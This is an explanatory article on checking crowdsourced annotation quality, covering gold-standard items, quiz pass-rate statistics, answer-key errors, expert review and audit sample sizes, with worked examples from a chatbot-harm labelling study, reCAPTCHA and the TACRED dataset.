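# Checking crowdsourced labels: gold-standard items, expert review, consensus and the weighting of annotators

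## What it means to check a label against a reference

Most AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and researchers test the finished systems on more such examples. Many of the labellers are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks over the internet, while others are contractors or specialists, and all of them make mistakes. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) gathered estimates that about 6% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for emotion. To find the wrong labels, somebody has to compare them with something else, called the reference.

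In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often chatbots give harmful replies. Two people read 1,050 replies and marked each one harmful or not, depending on whether the chatbot had gone along with a malicious request. For example, if a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, a refusal is harmless, but a reply that starts listing steps is harmful.

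Each reply is an item, each of the two readers is an annotator, and "harmful" or "not harmful" is the label. The true label is the one a reply would get if somebody applied the definition of harm correctly. An annotator's accuracy is the share of items on which their label matches the true one.

The two annotators, A and B for short, did not label alike. A marked 161 replies harmful and B marked 103, and they gave the same label to 92.57% of the replies. Those figures are enough to work out the rest:

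| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| A: not harmful | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

The table of A's and B's labels can't show whether B is a good annotator. If A's labels are the true ones, B found 93 of the 161 harmful replies (58%) and raised a false alarm on 10 of the 889 harmless ones (about 1%). Those rates make up B's confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, how often an annotator answers each possible class. If B's labels are the true ones, A found 93 of 103 harmful replies (90%) and raised a false alarm on 68 of 947 harmless ones (about 7%). The accuracy is 92.57% in both cases. So either B misses about two in five harmful replies, or A is too quick to label replies harmful.

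Another weakness of accuracy comes from the base rate, the share of all items that truly belong to a class. If B is right, just under 10% of these replies are harmful, so an annotator who marked every reply "not harmful" without reading any would score 90.2%. A, who read them all, would score little more than two points higher. The confusion matrix makes the problem obvious, because the annotator who read nothing would have zero harmful replies correctly identified.

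Harm is rarer still in the full collection of 41,944 replies from which the 1,050 came. The base rate there is 3.66%, so an annotator who marked every reply harmless would be right more than 96% of the time. The 3.66% is itself based on an AI model's labels. Mishra and colleagues had the model label the full collection after comparing its answers with those of A and B. The same model flagged 163 of the 1,050 replies, or 15.5%. The sample evidently had a far higher share of harmful replies than the full collection, so an accuracy measured on the sample does not carry over to the collection.

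### Every check uses a substitute

A and B were asked to label the 1,050 replies because nobody had the true labels for all of them, so we can't settle their disagreements by looking up the answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this point in a footnote. Whoever checks labels therefore has to compare them with a substitute for the truth, and three substitutes are in common use.

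Gold items are items whose answers the requester already knows. The requester mixes them into the ordinary work and uses each annotator's score on them to estimate that annotator's accuracy on everything else. In expert review, people who know more about the subject than the annotators check all the labels or a sample of them. Consensus needs no outside knowledge. Several annotators label the same item, and a majority vote or a statistical model combines their answers into one label, which then serves as the reference for checking each annotator's answer.

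The references used to check labels are themselves labels. An expert's verdict is one more person's label, the answer to a gold item often came from an expert, and a consensus label comes from the same people being checked. Each has some claim to be closer to the truth than a single crowdworker's answer, because experts know more and a consensus combines many answers, but the strength of that claim depends on the task.

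Rejecting a label often takes less knowledge than supplying the right one. As Harvey and colleagues point out, anyone can see that "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree without knowing the tree's species. This helps with glaring mistakes, but much less with labels for a chatbot reply that opens with a refusal and then partly explains the method it refused to give.

### Reliability and validity

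Calling labels "correct" can mean that they are reliable or that they are valid. Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling would give the same labels, and valid if they capture the concept they are meant to capture.

The chatbot study contains an example of the difference. Its roughly 6,000 prompts came from four older datasets, and each was already labelled malicious or benign. Any two careful people would probably call the question about the neighbour's Wi-Fi malicious, and would do so again next month, so its label is reliable. About half of the prompts carried the malicious label, but only 8.5% of them drew a harmful reply from any of the seven chatbots that Mishra and colleagues tried. Across the full collection, the label on the prompt matched the label on the reply 50.46% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The prompt labels may be good labels of requests, but they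 are nearly useless to a company that wants to estimate how often its chatbot does harm, and asking more people to label the prompts again would not change that.

A set of labels is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular purpose. The same prompt labels have another problem of this kind. In one of the source datasets, "malicious" means a harmful instruction, while in two others it means a prompt injection, which is text written to override the instructions given to a chatbot. Pooling the datasets therefore combines two concepts in one column.

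Klie and colleagues divide reliability into stability, where similar items get similar labels early and late in a project, and reproducibility, where different annotators working from the same guidelines arrive at the same labels. Researchers nearly always test reproducibility, by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Hardly anyone tests stability by giving an annotator the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found 56 papers that report doing so among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. When Harvey and colleagues raised the idea with one of their interviewees, the interviewee replied, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

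Klie and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity. It is necessary because a label that depends on who happened to pick up the item gives little information about the item. Projects run into trouble because reliability alone is not enough, and they can compute reliability but not validity.

People look for indirect signs that labels are valid. The most common is face validity, which means reading some labelled items and seeing whether they look right. Another is predictive validity, which is whether the labels help to predict something they ought to predict. This test can mislead when the thing predicted differs from what was labelled. Harvey and colleagues describe a project, studied by Catanzariti (2025), in which annotators marked fine-grained emotional states at particular moments in videos of faces. The team then judged the labels by whether a model trained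 on them could tell if a person was sad in general. A third sign is discriminant validity, which is whether the labels are unrelated to things they should have nothing to do with. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that in widely used tests of language understanding one could predict which annotator had written an example, so the examples reflected their writers as well as whatever they were supposed to measure.

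### Five sources of labelling problems

Harvey and colleagues argue that a difference between a label and its reference can have five sources, and that a mistake by the annotator is only one of them. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The five sources differ in where the problem lies, and therefore in what would fix it.

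They use "error" to mean that the annotator did not follow the instructions. For example, someone labelling the sentiment of a text might go by keywords instead of reading the whole text. The remedy is to retrain annotators, give them feedback, or remove those who do not improve.

With ambiguity the instructions are at fault, because they do not contain enough to determine the answer. One interviewee had worked on a project that looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people constantly interrupt each other. If a lawyer makes the same insinuation three times in one broken-up exchange, is that one instance or three? Until the team had decided, no annotator could get it right. The remedy is to improve the instructions or redefine the set of labels. (This team chose to label larger stretches of text. That raised agreement, and it also threw away the repetition, which the interviewee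 thought mattered.)

An impossible item can look similar from the outside, but it lacks the information needed to label it. Another interviewee asked crowdworkers how clear the terms of service on various websites were, and had to decide whether to strip out the formatting code. Stripping it made the text easier to read but risked losing the bold type and font sizes. If clarity depends on those, workers can't judge it from plain text, however detailed their instructions are. The only options are to prepare the data differently or drop the item.

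A task is subjective when the answer depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions. Even tasks that sound factual can be subjective, such as judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph. The scheme's suggested remedies are better instructions and a better set of labels, the same as for ambiguity. This is the least convincing part of the scheme, because stricter instructions can make people answer alike only by specifying whose judgement counts, which is a choice about what to measure rather than a way to correct errors.

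The last source is the identity of the annotator. If the purpose is to learn which of two answers people prefer, and a crowdworker pastes the question into a chatbot, the label is wrong even if it looks sensible, because it doesn't record a person's preference. The only remedy is to remove such annotators.

Confusing these sources of low agreement can harm annotators. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treated every case of low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Where the instructions were at fault, this was unfair and did not improve the labels. Some inexpensive checks can help tell the sources apart. Giving annotators the option "this item cannot be labelled" helps to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. Giving the same person the same item twice helps to separate subjectivity from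 ambiguity, presumably because people repeat their opinions more consistently than their guesses.

A and B, for example, disagreed on 78 replies, and A saw harm in 68 of them where B did not. If they had been equally careful and applied the same rule, each would have been the one to see harm in about 39. So either one of them was much less careful than the other, which is error, or they had different ideas of what counts as going along with a malicious request, which is ambiguity or subjectivity. Someone would have to read the 78 replies to tell which, because the counts fit both explanations.

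The five sources are descriptive categories, and nobody has measured how common each one is. The interviewees were all researchers in North America, and most had worked on five or fewer annotation projects. A group of full-time crowdworkers might well have produced different categories.

### How often each check appears in print

Three surveys of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, have counted the checks that researchers describe. Klie and colleagues went through 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found 298 in which people had labelled or written the data. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts written by AI models. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers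 published between 2018 and 2025.

| What the paper reports | Klie and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 52% | 46% | about 40% |
| Control questions, or filtering of bad answers | 9% (control questions only) | 6% (attention checks and the like) | 25% (any filtering afterwards) |
| Error rate from inspecting labels | 18% | not counted | not counted |
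| No stated way of settling conflicts | 46% | about 70% | 76% |

The rows of the table are not exactly comparable. For instance, the 46% covers only papers with conflicting labels to settle, while the 76% includes tasks in which one person labelled each item or the researchers averaged the answers. The order is still clear enough to show that researchers report agreement more often than any other check. It is also the only check in the table that needs no reference from outside the group of annotators. A third of the papers that Klie and colleagues counted mentioned no way of estimating quality.

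Adjudication turns several conflicting labels for an item into one final label. Among the papers to which it applied, Klie and colleagues found that 34% used majority vote and 14% used manual curation, in which a skilled person decides each case. Only two papers (1%) used probabilistic aggregation, which estimates how far to trust each annotator with a statistical model, although the best-known such model dates from 1979. Similarly, in the newer survey, only five of the 2,667 tasks settled conflicts by giving some annotators' votes more weight than others'.

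Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that the papers gave some information about where annotators were recruited for around 90% of tasks, and reported their level of expertise and the number of items they labelled for about 86%. Usable guidelines were available for 34% of tasks. The papers mentioned the annotators' command of the language for 24% and their training for 19%. Papers that use people to evaluate a model leave out more of these details than papers that build a dataset, even though their main result may depend on those people's judgements.

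These counts cover only what authors wrote down. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against assuming that an unreported practice didn't happen, and the interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest that some checks do go unreported. Eight of their ten interviewees looked over a portion of the labels by hand, seven computed agreement and four compared labels with gold answers. The manual review was informal and none of them published the results, so a survey of papers would miss it. The counts may also be biased in the other direction, because Klie and colleagues drew on popular datasets from leading conferences and expect their figures to make the field look better than it is.

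Deciding what a paper reports is also labelling. For the 2024 survey, one author did all the labelling, with repeated passes to catch mistakes. For the 2,667 tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues first had two people label each paper in a small set. The two readers agreed on whether a paper described any filtering of bad answers only 66% of the time, so the 25% in the table is a rough figure.

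## Gold-standard items: questions whose answers are already known

In the late 2000s, tens of thousands of websites used reCAPTCHA, a test that required visitors to type two distorted words. It kept out automated programs and used people's answers to transcribe old books and newspapers. The system had the correct spelling of one word, the control word, on file. The other word came from a scanned page, and text-recognition software had failed to read it. The two words appeared in random order, as von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explain in *reCAPTCHA* (2008). If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system recorded the answer to the other word as a plausible guess.

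The control word was a gold item, and every gold item since has been used for the same reason. Someone who gets the known items right probably gets the unknown ones right too, as long as both are about equally hard and look alike.

The system also used visitors' answers to create new gold-standard items. An unknown word became a control word if the first three people to see it typed the same thing and neither text-recognition program had read it that way. On 50 old newspaper articles, the finished transcription got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for one of the programs on its own.

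In most labelling projects, somebody has to write the answer to every gold item. Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed that a program generate the items instead. For instance, it could replace the correct phone number in a restaurant listing with a different one, so that the answer to "is this number correct?" becomes "no". According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues), the method yields more gold per question at no extra cost. It only suits tasks in which a program can introduce a known error into an item.

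### From the answer key to removal

Appen, a company that recruits annotators and sells software for managing their work, describes the usual procedure in its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. The requester picks some of the items that need labels and enters the correct answer to each (the answer key), with a reason for it. An older Appen help page, *Test Question Best Practices*, recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job and says annotators should not be able to tell them from the other items.

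New annotators start with a quiz that contains only gold items. The requester sets its length and the minimum accuracy. Those who pass move on to pages of ordinary items with gold items mixed in, and the requester chooses how often gold items appear. Each answer to a gold item updates the annotator's running score. Annotators also see the correct answer and the reason for it, unless the requester hides the answers, so they learn from the gold items too.

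An older lesson, Appen's *Quality Management*, explains most clearly what happens to an annotator who does badly. Anyone whose score falls below the minimum at any point loses access to the job. The final output excludes all their labels, including those from before the score fell, and other annotators redo the work.

In that older version, no annotator saw the same gold item twice, so the number of gold items limited how much each person could do. If a job has 60 gold items, the quiz uses 10, and every ten-item page contains one, an annotator runs out of them after 50 pages, or 450 ordinary items. The current software lets the requester lift this limit, but any work past it is unchecked.

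Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, used a similar procedure on two other platforms. Their annotators looked at AI-generated pictures of ambiguous words, such as "bark" or "crane", and marked which meanings they could see. Of 7,765 people who started a five-item training round, 6,477 got at least three items right. Of the 5,297 who then finished a 21-item exam, 1,138 reached the pass mark of 18. During the real work, about one assignment in ten was a hidden gold item, and 455 annotators lost access for failing these. So many failures are surprising after such a strict exam. These annotators may have become careless or been lucky in the exam.

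*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators named the emotion in recordings of actors speaking Thai. The paper dates the collection to 2021. To qualify, applicants had to watch a tutorial video, identify an animal noise played partway through it, and label at least 5 of 10 sample recordings correctly. Of 1,759 applicants, 984 passed. Each batch of ten recordings then contained two gold items and one recording that appeared twice. Annotators had to score above 50% on the gold items and give the same answer to the repeated recording more than half the time. If they failed either check, the platform deleted their labels, and other people relabelled any recording left with fewer than three labels.

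Over six rounds of work, 143 of 1,064 annotators failed the checks, counting each person once per round. Of the 143, 40 passed the gold check and failed only on the repeated recordings, so the gold check alone would have missed more than a quarter of the people the project considered unreliable.

### How often a quiz gets it wrong

A quiz is a small sample of somebody's work, and small samples are noisy. Suppose an annotator gets each gold item right with probability p, independently of the others. On a quiz of n items with a pass mark of c, the chance of passing is the sum, over every score j from c to n, of

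C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing which j items the annotator gets right. For a pass mark of 70%, this gives:

| Quiz | An 80% accurate annotator fails | A 60% accurate annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gold items, 7 to pass | 12% | 38% |
| 50 gold items, 35 to pass | 3% | 10% |

A ten-item quiz is too short. If half the applicants are 80% accurate and half are 60% accurate, about 30% of those who pass the short quiz are from the less accurate group, compared with 9% of those who pass the long one. On yes-or-no items, someone guessing at random passes the short quiz 17% of the time.

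A higher pass mark keeps out more weak annotators but also more good ones. In the 21-item exam that Kaskov and colleagues used, an annotator who was 90% accurate would fail 15% of the time, and one who was 80% accurate would pass 37% of the time. So luck could explain some of the 455 later failures.

A less obvious problem with removing annotators as soon as their running score dips is that every extra check is another chance to remove a good one through bad luck. Suppose the requester starts checking at the tenth gold item and removes anyone whose score is below 70% after that item or any later one. By the fiftieth gold item, this rule has removed about a third of the annotators who are 80% accurate, whereas a single check at the fiftieth would have removed 3% of them. It has also removed all but about 2% of those who are 60% accurate. The rule is good at keeping out weak annotators, but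 it also wastes a lot of good work, because it discards each removed annotator's correct labels along with the wrong ones.

A requester can reduce this waste by asking for more evidence before removing anyone. In one design that Hettiachchi and colleagues tested, an annotator who failed a gold item immediately got another one. The system blocked people only if they failed three in a row and their average was also too low. Alternatively, a requester can keep everyone's labels and use the gold scores to weight each person's answers.

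### How much of the work to spend on gold

Every gold item takes up time that an annotator could have spent on an item whose answer is unknown. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between the two kinds of item when annotators estimate continuous quantities, such as the price of a household product. The same trade-off applies to labels like "harmful" or "not harmful", though their results don't carry over exactly.

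In their simplest model, an annotator's answer is the true value, plus a personal bias, plus random noise that is equally large for everyone. The requester estimates each person's bias from the gold items, subtracts it from that person's other answers, and averages the corrected answers to each real item. If everyone answers ℓ items, of which k are gold, the average squared error is proportional to

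(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

Adding gold items shrinks the numerator, because the requester knows each bias better, but it also shrinks the denominator, because fewer answers go to the real items. The best number of gold items, k, is close to the square root of ℓ. For 100 items, the exact optimum is 9.

It helps to compare the error with an ideal case, in which the requester already knows every bias and can spend all 100 answers on real items:

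| Gold items out of 100 | Error, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 times |
| 5 | 1.26 times |
| 9 | 1.22 times |
| 20 | 1.31 times |
| 50 | 2.04 times |

Any number between 5 and 20 gives nearly the same result. If annotators differ in noise as well as bias, the optimum rises to about 15.

Because of the square root, the best share of gold falls as people do more work. Someone who answers 1,000 items needs only 31 gold items, or about 3%. By this standard, the fixed rates of 10% or 20% in the speech and picture projects are too high for annotators who stay a long time. But the model assumes that people never change. If annotators get tired or careless, a requester needs gold throughout the job to notice.

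Liu and colleagues can use only nine gold items, fewer than the screening figures above suggest, because they never remove anybody. They average over several people, so a bad estimate of one person's bias does little damage. With a pass mark, the same bad estimate can lead to a wrong decision about whether that person can keep working.

The requester can use even fewer gold items by also estimating each person's bias from the ordinary items. Someone who guesses lower than everyone else on the same products probably underestimates. The best number of gold items per person then falls to roughly ℓ divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per person and 10,000 ordinary items, that is one gold item each.

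Some gold-standard items are still necessary, because comparing annotators with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. For example, Liu and colleagues found that all 155 students who estimated the prices of 80 household products tended to guess too low.

The saving also depends on having the right model of the errors annotators make. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues gave the annotators biases but analysed their answers with a model that assumed there were none. The method that used all the answers needed almost half of them to be gold, and it still did worse than scoring annotators on gold alone. They recommend that requesters who doubt their model score annotators on the gold items only, or find a better model. That seems right to me as a default for new projects, since nobody yet knows how the annotators err.

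### When a good score is misleading

If a requester draws gold items at random from the chatbot replies, the annotator who marks everything harmless without reading will again score about 90% against B's labels. This annotator passes the ten-item quiz 99% of the time, more often than an honest annotator who is 80% accurate. Lengthening the quiz to 50 items raises this annotator's chance of passing to almost 100%.

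Appen's older advice is to have equal numbers of gold items with the answers "yes" and "no", so that somebody who always answers "no" gets exactly half of them right and fails. But the score then no longer estimates accuracy on the real work. If A's labels are the true ones, B caught 58% of the harmful replies and 99% of the harmless ones. B would score 78% on a balanced gold set, despite being right on 93% of the actual replies. The requester can avoid this problem by scoring the two kinds of gold item separately, which gives B's confusion matrix, and weighting the two scores by the base rate.

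Gold items also tend to be easier than the real work, since requesters choose items whose answers they are sure of. In the speech project, directors picked recordings whose emotion any attentive listener should recognise. Kaskov and colleagues likewise used pictures with unambiguous answers, yet annotators failed to reach the required agreement on 9% of the real pictures, even with up to nine answers each. An annotator who is right on 95% of clear items and 60% of hard ones would score 95% on a gold set of clear items, but only 77.5% on real work split evenly between the two. Easy gold items can catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't show who is good at the hard cases.

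Some items have more than one reasonable answer. Appen gives the example of a tweet that one person would call "slightly positive" and another "highly positive", and its software lets the requester accept both. Accepting both is fairer to careful annotators but makes guessing easier. With five options per item, a random guesser passes the ten-item quiz about 0.1% of the time if each item has one accepted answer, and 5% of the time if each has two. Leaving such items out of the gold set avoids this problem but again makes the gold items easier than the actual work.

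When a requester uses a gold item many times, annotators can come to recognize it. Once they do, a correct answer to it is weak evidence about the rest of their work.

### Errors in the answer key

People write answer keys, so the keys contain mistakes. Let a be an annotator's accuracy and r the accuracy of the key, and suppose that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no item the annotator's answer matches the key if both are right, which has probability ar, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − r). So

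measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the answer key is 95% accurate, an annotator who is 90% accurate scores 86% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). A perfect annotator scores 95%, and someone who tosses a coin still scores 50%. Errors in the key therefore lower the scores of the best annotators most and make good and bad annotators harder to tell apart. With this key, an 80% accurate annotator fails the ten-item quiz 18% of the time instead of 12%.

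If the requester knows how accurate the key is, the formula can be solved for the annotator's true accuracy: a = (measured accuracy − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1). This assumes that the annotator's mistakes are independent of the key's, which is doubtful, because an item that misleads the person writing the key will often mislead annotators too. The annotator in the example, whose true accuracy is 90%, would measure 95% if they were wrong on every item where the key is wrong, and 85% if their mistakes never coincided with the key's.

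The reCAPTCHA project shows how much errors in an answer key can matter. To measure the system's accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe the 24,080 words of the newspaper articles, which served as the key. The researchers then rechecked every word on which a transcription differed from the professionals' version, and found 189 mistakes by the professionals. The system made 216. If the researchers had trusted the key, they could have counted as many as 405 errors, for an accuracy of 98.3%, which is below the industry's standard of "over 99%".

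However, they rechecked only the disagreements, which is the natural way to look for mistakes in an answer key but misses any mistakes that the annotators also made.

Annotators can also help find faulty gold items. Chang, Paritosh and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Semantic Frame Annotation*, trained non-experts to work out which kind of situation a word in a sentence refers to, and found that the trainees could spot errors in the gold examples used to teach them. Appen's software lets annotators contest a gold item and shows the requester how often they miss or contest each one. If the requester corrects or disables an item, the scores of everyone who got it wrong change, and people who lost access because of it can go back to work.

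### Showing annotators how they did

Gold items that reveal the correct answer afterwards are called visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, by asking workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. They used 140 photographs with between 1 and 14 faces each. The score for a face is the area that the worker's box shares with the correct box, divided by the area that the two cover together, and a missed face scores zero. With no special measures, the average was 73.7 out of 100, and it fell as the number of faces rose. (A gold set of photographs with only a few faces would thus have made the workers look better than they were.)

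The team tried several ways to improve on this:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No special measures | 73.7 |
| Workers add to and correct each other's boxes | 55.6 |
| Low basic pay, plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Photographs split into small tasks, faces located from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Photographs split into small tasks, faces located by other workers | 71.7 |
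| Visible gold, one photograph in five | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with a displayed running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Only visible gold did better than the original setup. After each gold photograph, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own and the number of faces they had missed. Adding a warning about poor work or a bonus for good work made no significant difference. Quality held steady when gold photographs continued throughout, but when they all came at the start, it declined as workers did more photographs, and an entry quiz alone would miss that decline.

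The final version raised the score by 5.6 points, a relative gain of 7.5%. Hettiachchi and colleagues credit the clear feedback about rewards and penalties. But this version also blocked weak workers, so some of the gain may come from their removal rather than from the remaining workers improving. The original setup also had only 24 workers, all of whom had already qualified for this kind of task.

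If annotators see the answers to gold-standard items, they learn any mistakes in the answer key. But they can only object to an answer if they have seen it.

### Annotators who answer with a language model

In reCAPTCHA, a correct control word was good evidence that a person had typed it, because each control word was one that both text-recognition programs had failed to read. Ordinary gold items don't provide this evidence, because an annotator who pastes the question into a language model gets full credit whenever the model's answer matches the key. A model is most likely to be right on easy gold items with clear answers.

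The best recent evidence on how often this happens concerns written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The survey also cites a figure of 34% for participants on the platform Prolific who admit to using language models on open-ended questions. Checks on attention don't seem to keep models out: of the 44 researchers who noticed them, 19 had used such checks. (Nine of the survey's own 155 respondents said that they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

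These figures can't be applied directly to labelling. People may be more tempted to use a model when writing an answer, because it takes much longer than ticking a box. But model use is harder to notice in labels. Nearly two thirds of the 44 researchers had recognised it by the writing style, which labels don't have. Zhang, Pang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) that software that detects AI-written text is unsuited to multiple-choice answers for the same reason.

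If the requester wants correct labels rather than people's preferences, a model's correct answers may be good enough, although it would be cheaper to ask the model directly. But annotators who use the same model make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong.

Even annotators who do look at the items can drift towards a model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. If the people who write an answer key work from such suggestions, the key will probably move towards the model's answers too, and annotators who copy the model will then get higher gold scores than they deserve.

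Zhang and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The requester has a language model label the items, then measures whether annotators agree with each other beyond what the model's labels explain. Suppose the model labels 100 replies harmless, and two careful annotators both mark the same 10 of them harmful. The annotators agree on every reply, but one's label for a reply would match the other's label for a different reply about 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Each annotator's score is the difference, 18 points. An annotator who copies the model marks all 100 harmless and matches a careful annotator 90% of the time whether the replies are the same or different, and so scores zero.

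This was the most robust of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared in tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats. It works best if the requester uses the same model as the annotators, because different models make somewhat different mistakes. It is designed to catch people who copy the model or guess on some of the items. Someone who reads each item and mixes their own judgement with the model's is much harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues think that catching them may take many items with verified answers.

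## Expert review and adjudication

Gold items test annotators on a small number of questions chosen in advance. A requester can check the labels on the ordinary items by asking someone with more relevant knowledge to review them.

Suppose an expert on chatbot safety checks the labels that A and B gave to the 1,050 replies. The expert could do any of four jobs, all called expert review.

The expert could audit a random sample of A's labels, say 200, and count the wrong ones. This estimates how often A is wrong but leaves the other 850 labels as they were. The expert could also go through all 1,050 replies with A's label on the screen and correct the mistakes. A third option is to settle only the 78 replies on which A and B disagree. This takes much less work, but nobody then checks the other 972, which may include harmful replies that both annotators missed. Finally, the expert could label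 every reply without knowing what A or B chose, and compare the labels afterwards.

### Reviewing with the first label in view

*VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had three crowdworkers score each of 3,090 charts and dashboards on six qualities, such as whether the colours go well together. Software flagged items whose scores differed widely and proposed corrections, such as dropping an outlying score. Three experts then reviewed every item and accepted, changed or rejected the proposals.

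The danger is that reviewers anchor on the answer they are shown and change it only when something looks clearly wrong. Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop* drifted towards a language model's suggestions in much this way, but they were not reviewing another person's work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about expert review. To measure anchoring among their experts, Xie and colleagues would have needed a second group of experts to score the same charts without seeing any proposals.

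An anchored reviewer leaves errors in the data and also underestimates how many there are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 of them. The reviewer will report an error rate of 6% when the true rate was 10%, and 4% of the labels will still be wrong after the review.

Experts who label from scratch can't be anchored, but they add mistakes of their own. If the expert in this example is 95% accurate on yes-or-no items, and their mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', they will disagree with 95 of the 100 wrong labels and 45 of the 900 right ones. The error rate then appears to be 14% instead of 10%, for the same reason that a faulty answer key lowers the scores of good annotators. Someone has to recheck the 140 disagreements, preferably without knowing which label came from the expert.

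### How many labels to audit

An audit's result depends partly on which items happened to be in the sample. If the expert finds errors in a share p of n randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If many people audited the same dataset with different random samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. To get a margin of 2 percentage points when the error rate is 5%, we can solve for n:

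n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.

| Items audited | Margin at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 4.3 points |
| 200 | ± 3.0 points |
| 456 | ± 2.0 points |
| 1,825 | ± 1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many items. The dataset's size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 456 items are enough for 10,000 labels or 10 million.

Klie and colleagues recommend auditing at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. In the papers they surveyed, the median audit covered 200 items and the median error rate was 6%. With those figures, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many had picked a round number.

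The formula breaks down when the expert finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. It is better to work out how high the true error rate could be without making that result very unlikely. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in 100 items is (1 − e)^100, which is 37% for an error rate of 1%, 13% for 2% and 5% for 3%. So a clean audit of 100 items is good evidence that the error rate is not much above 3%, but it can't distinguish a dataset with 1% errors from a perfect one. After a clean audit, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items checked, so claiming an error rate below 1% requires about 300 items without an error.

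### Why the TACRED audit came out so low

These intervals account for sampling error, but not for an expert who applies the wrong standard. TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 sentences, shows how much the standard can matter. Each label gives the relation between two highlighted phrases in a sentence, such as a person and their city of birth, or "no relation". When the dataset came out in 2017, its creators had inspected 300 random sentences and judged 6.7% of the labels wrong.

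Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) later had crowdworkers relabel the whole TACRED dataset for *Re-TACRED*. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences.

The small sample can't be the main reason the audit found so few errors, although Klie and colleagues present this as a lesson in auditing enough items. Finding 20 errors in 300 sentences gives an interval of roughly 4% to 10% for the error rate. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong by the creators' own standard, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 errors, and the chance of finding only 20 would have been practically zero. A larger audit by the same people would probably have given a more precise figure close to 6.7%.

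A likelier explanation is that the two teams defined a correct label differently. The original guidelines were unclear about sentences in which both phrases refer to the same person, such as "Holly" and "her". These make up nearly 10% of the dataset, and Stoica and colleagues extended an existing label to cover them. They also widened the relation linking an organisation to its headquarters city to include any city where it has a branch. For a sentence that mentions a company's Chicago branch, "no relation" could therefore be correct under the old definition but not the new one.

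The original annotators saw only the relations that fitted the recorded types of the two phrases. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% had a wrong type, such as a law centre recorded as a person, so the right answer was missing from the list. An auditor who checks only whether the annotator chose the best available option would miss these errors.

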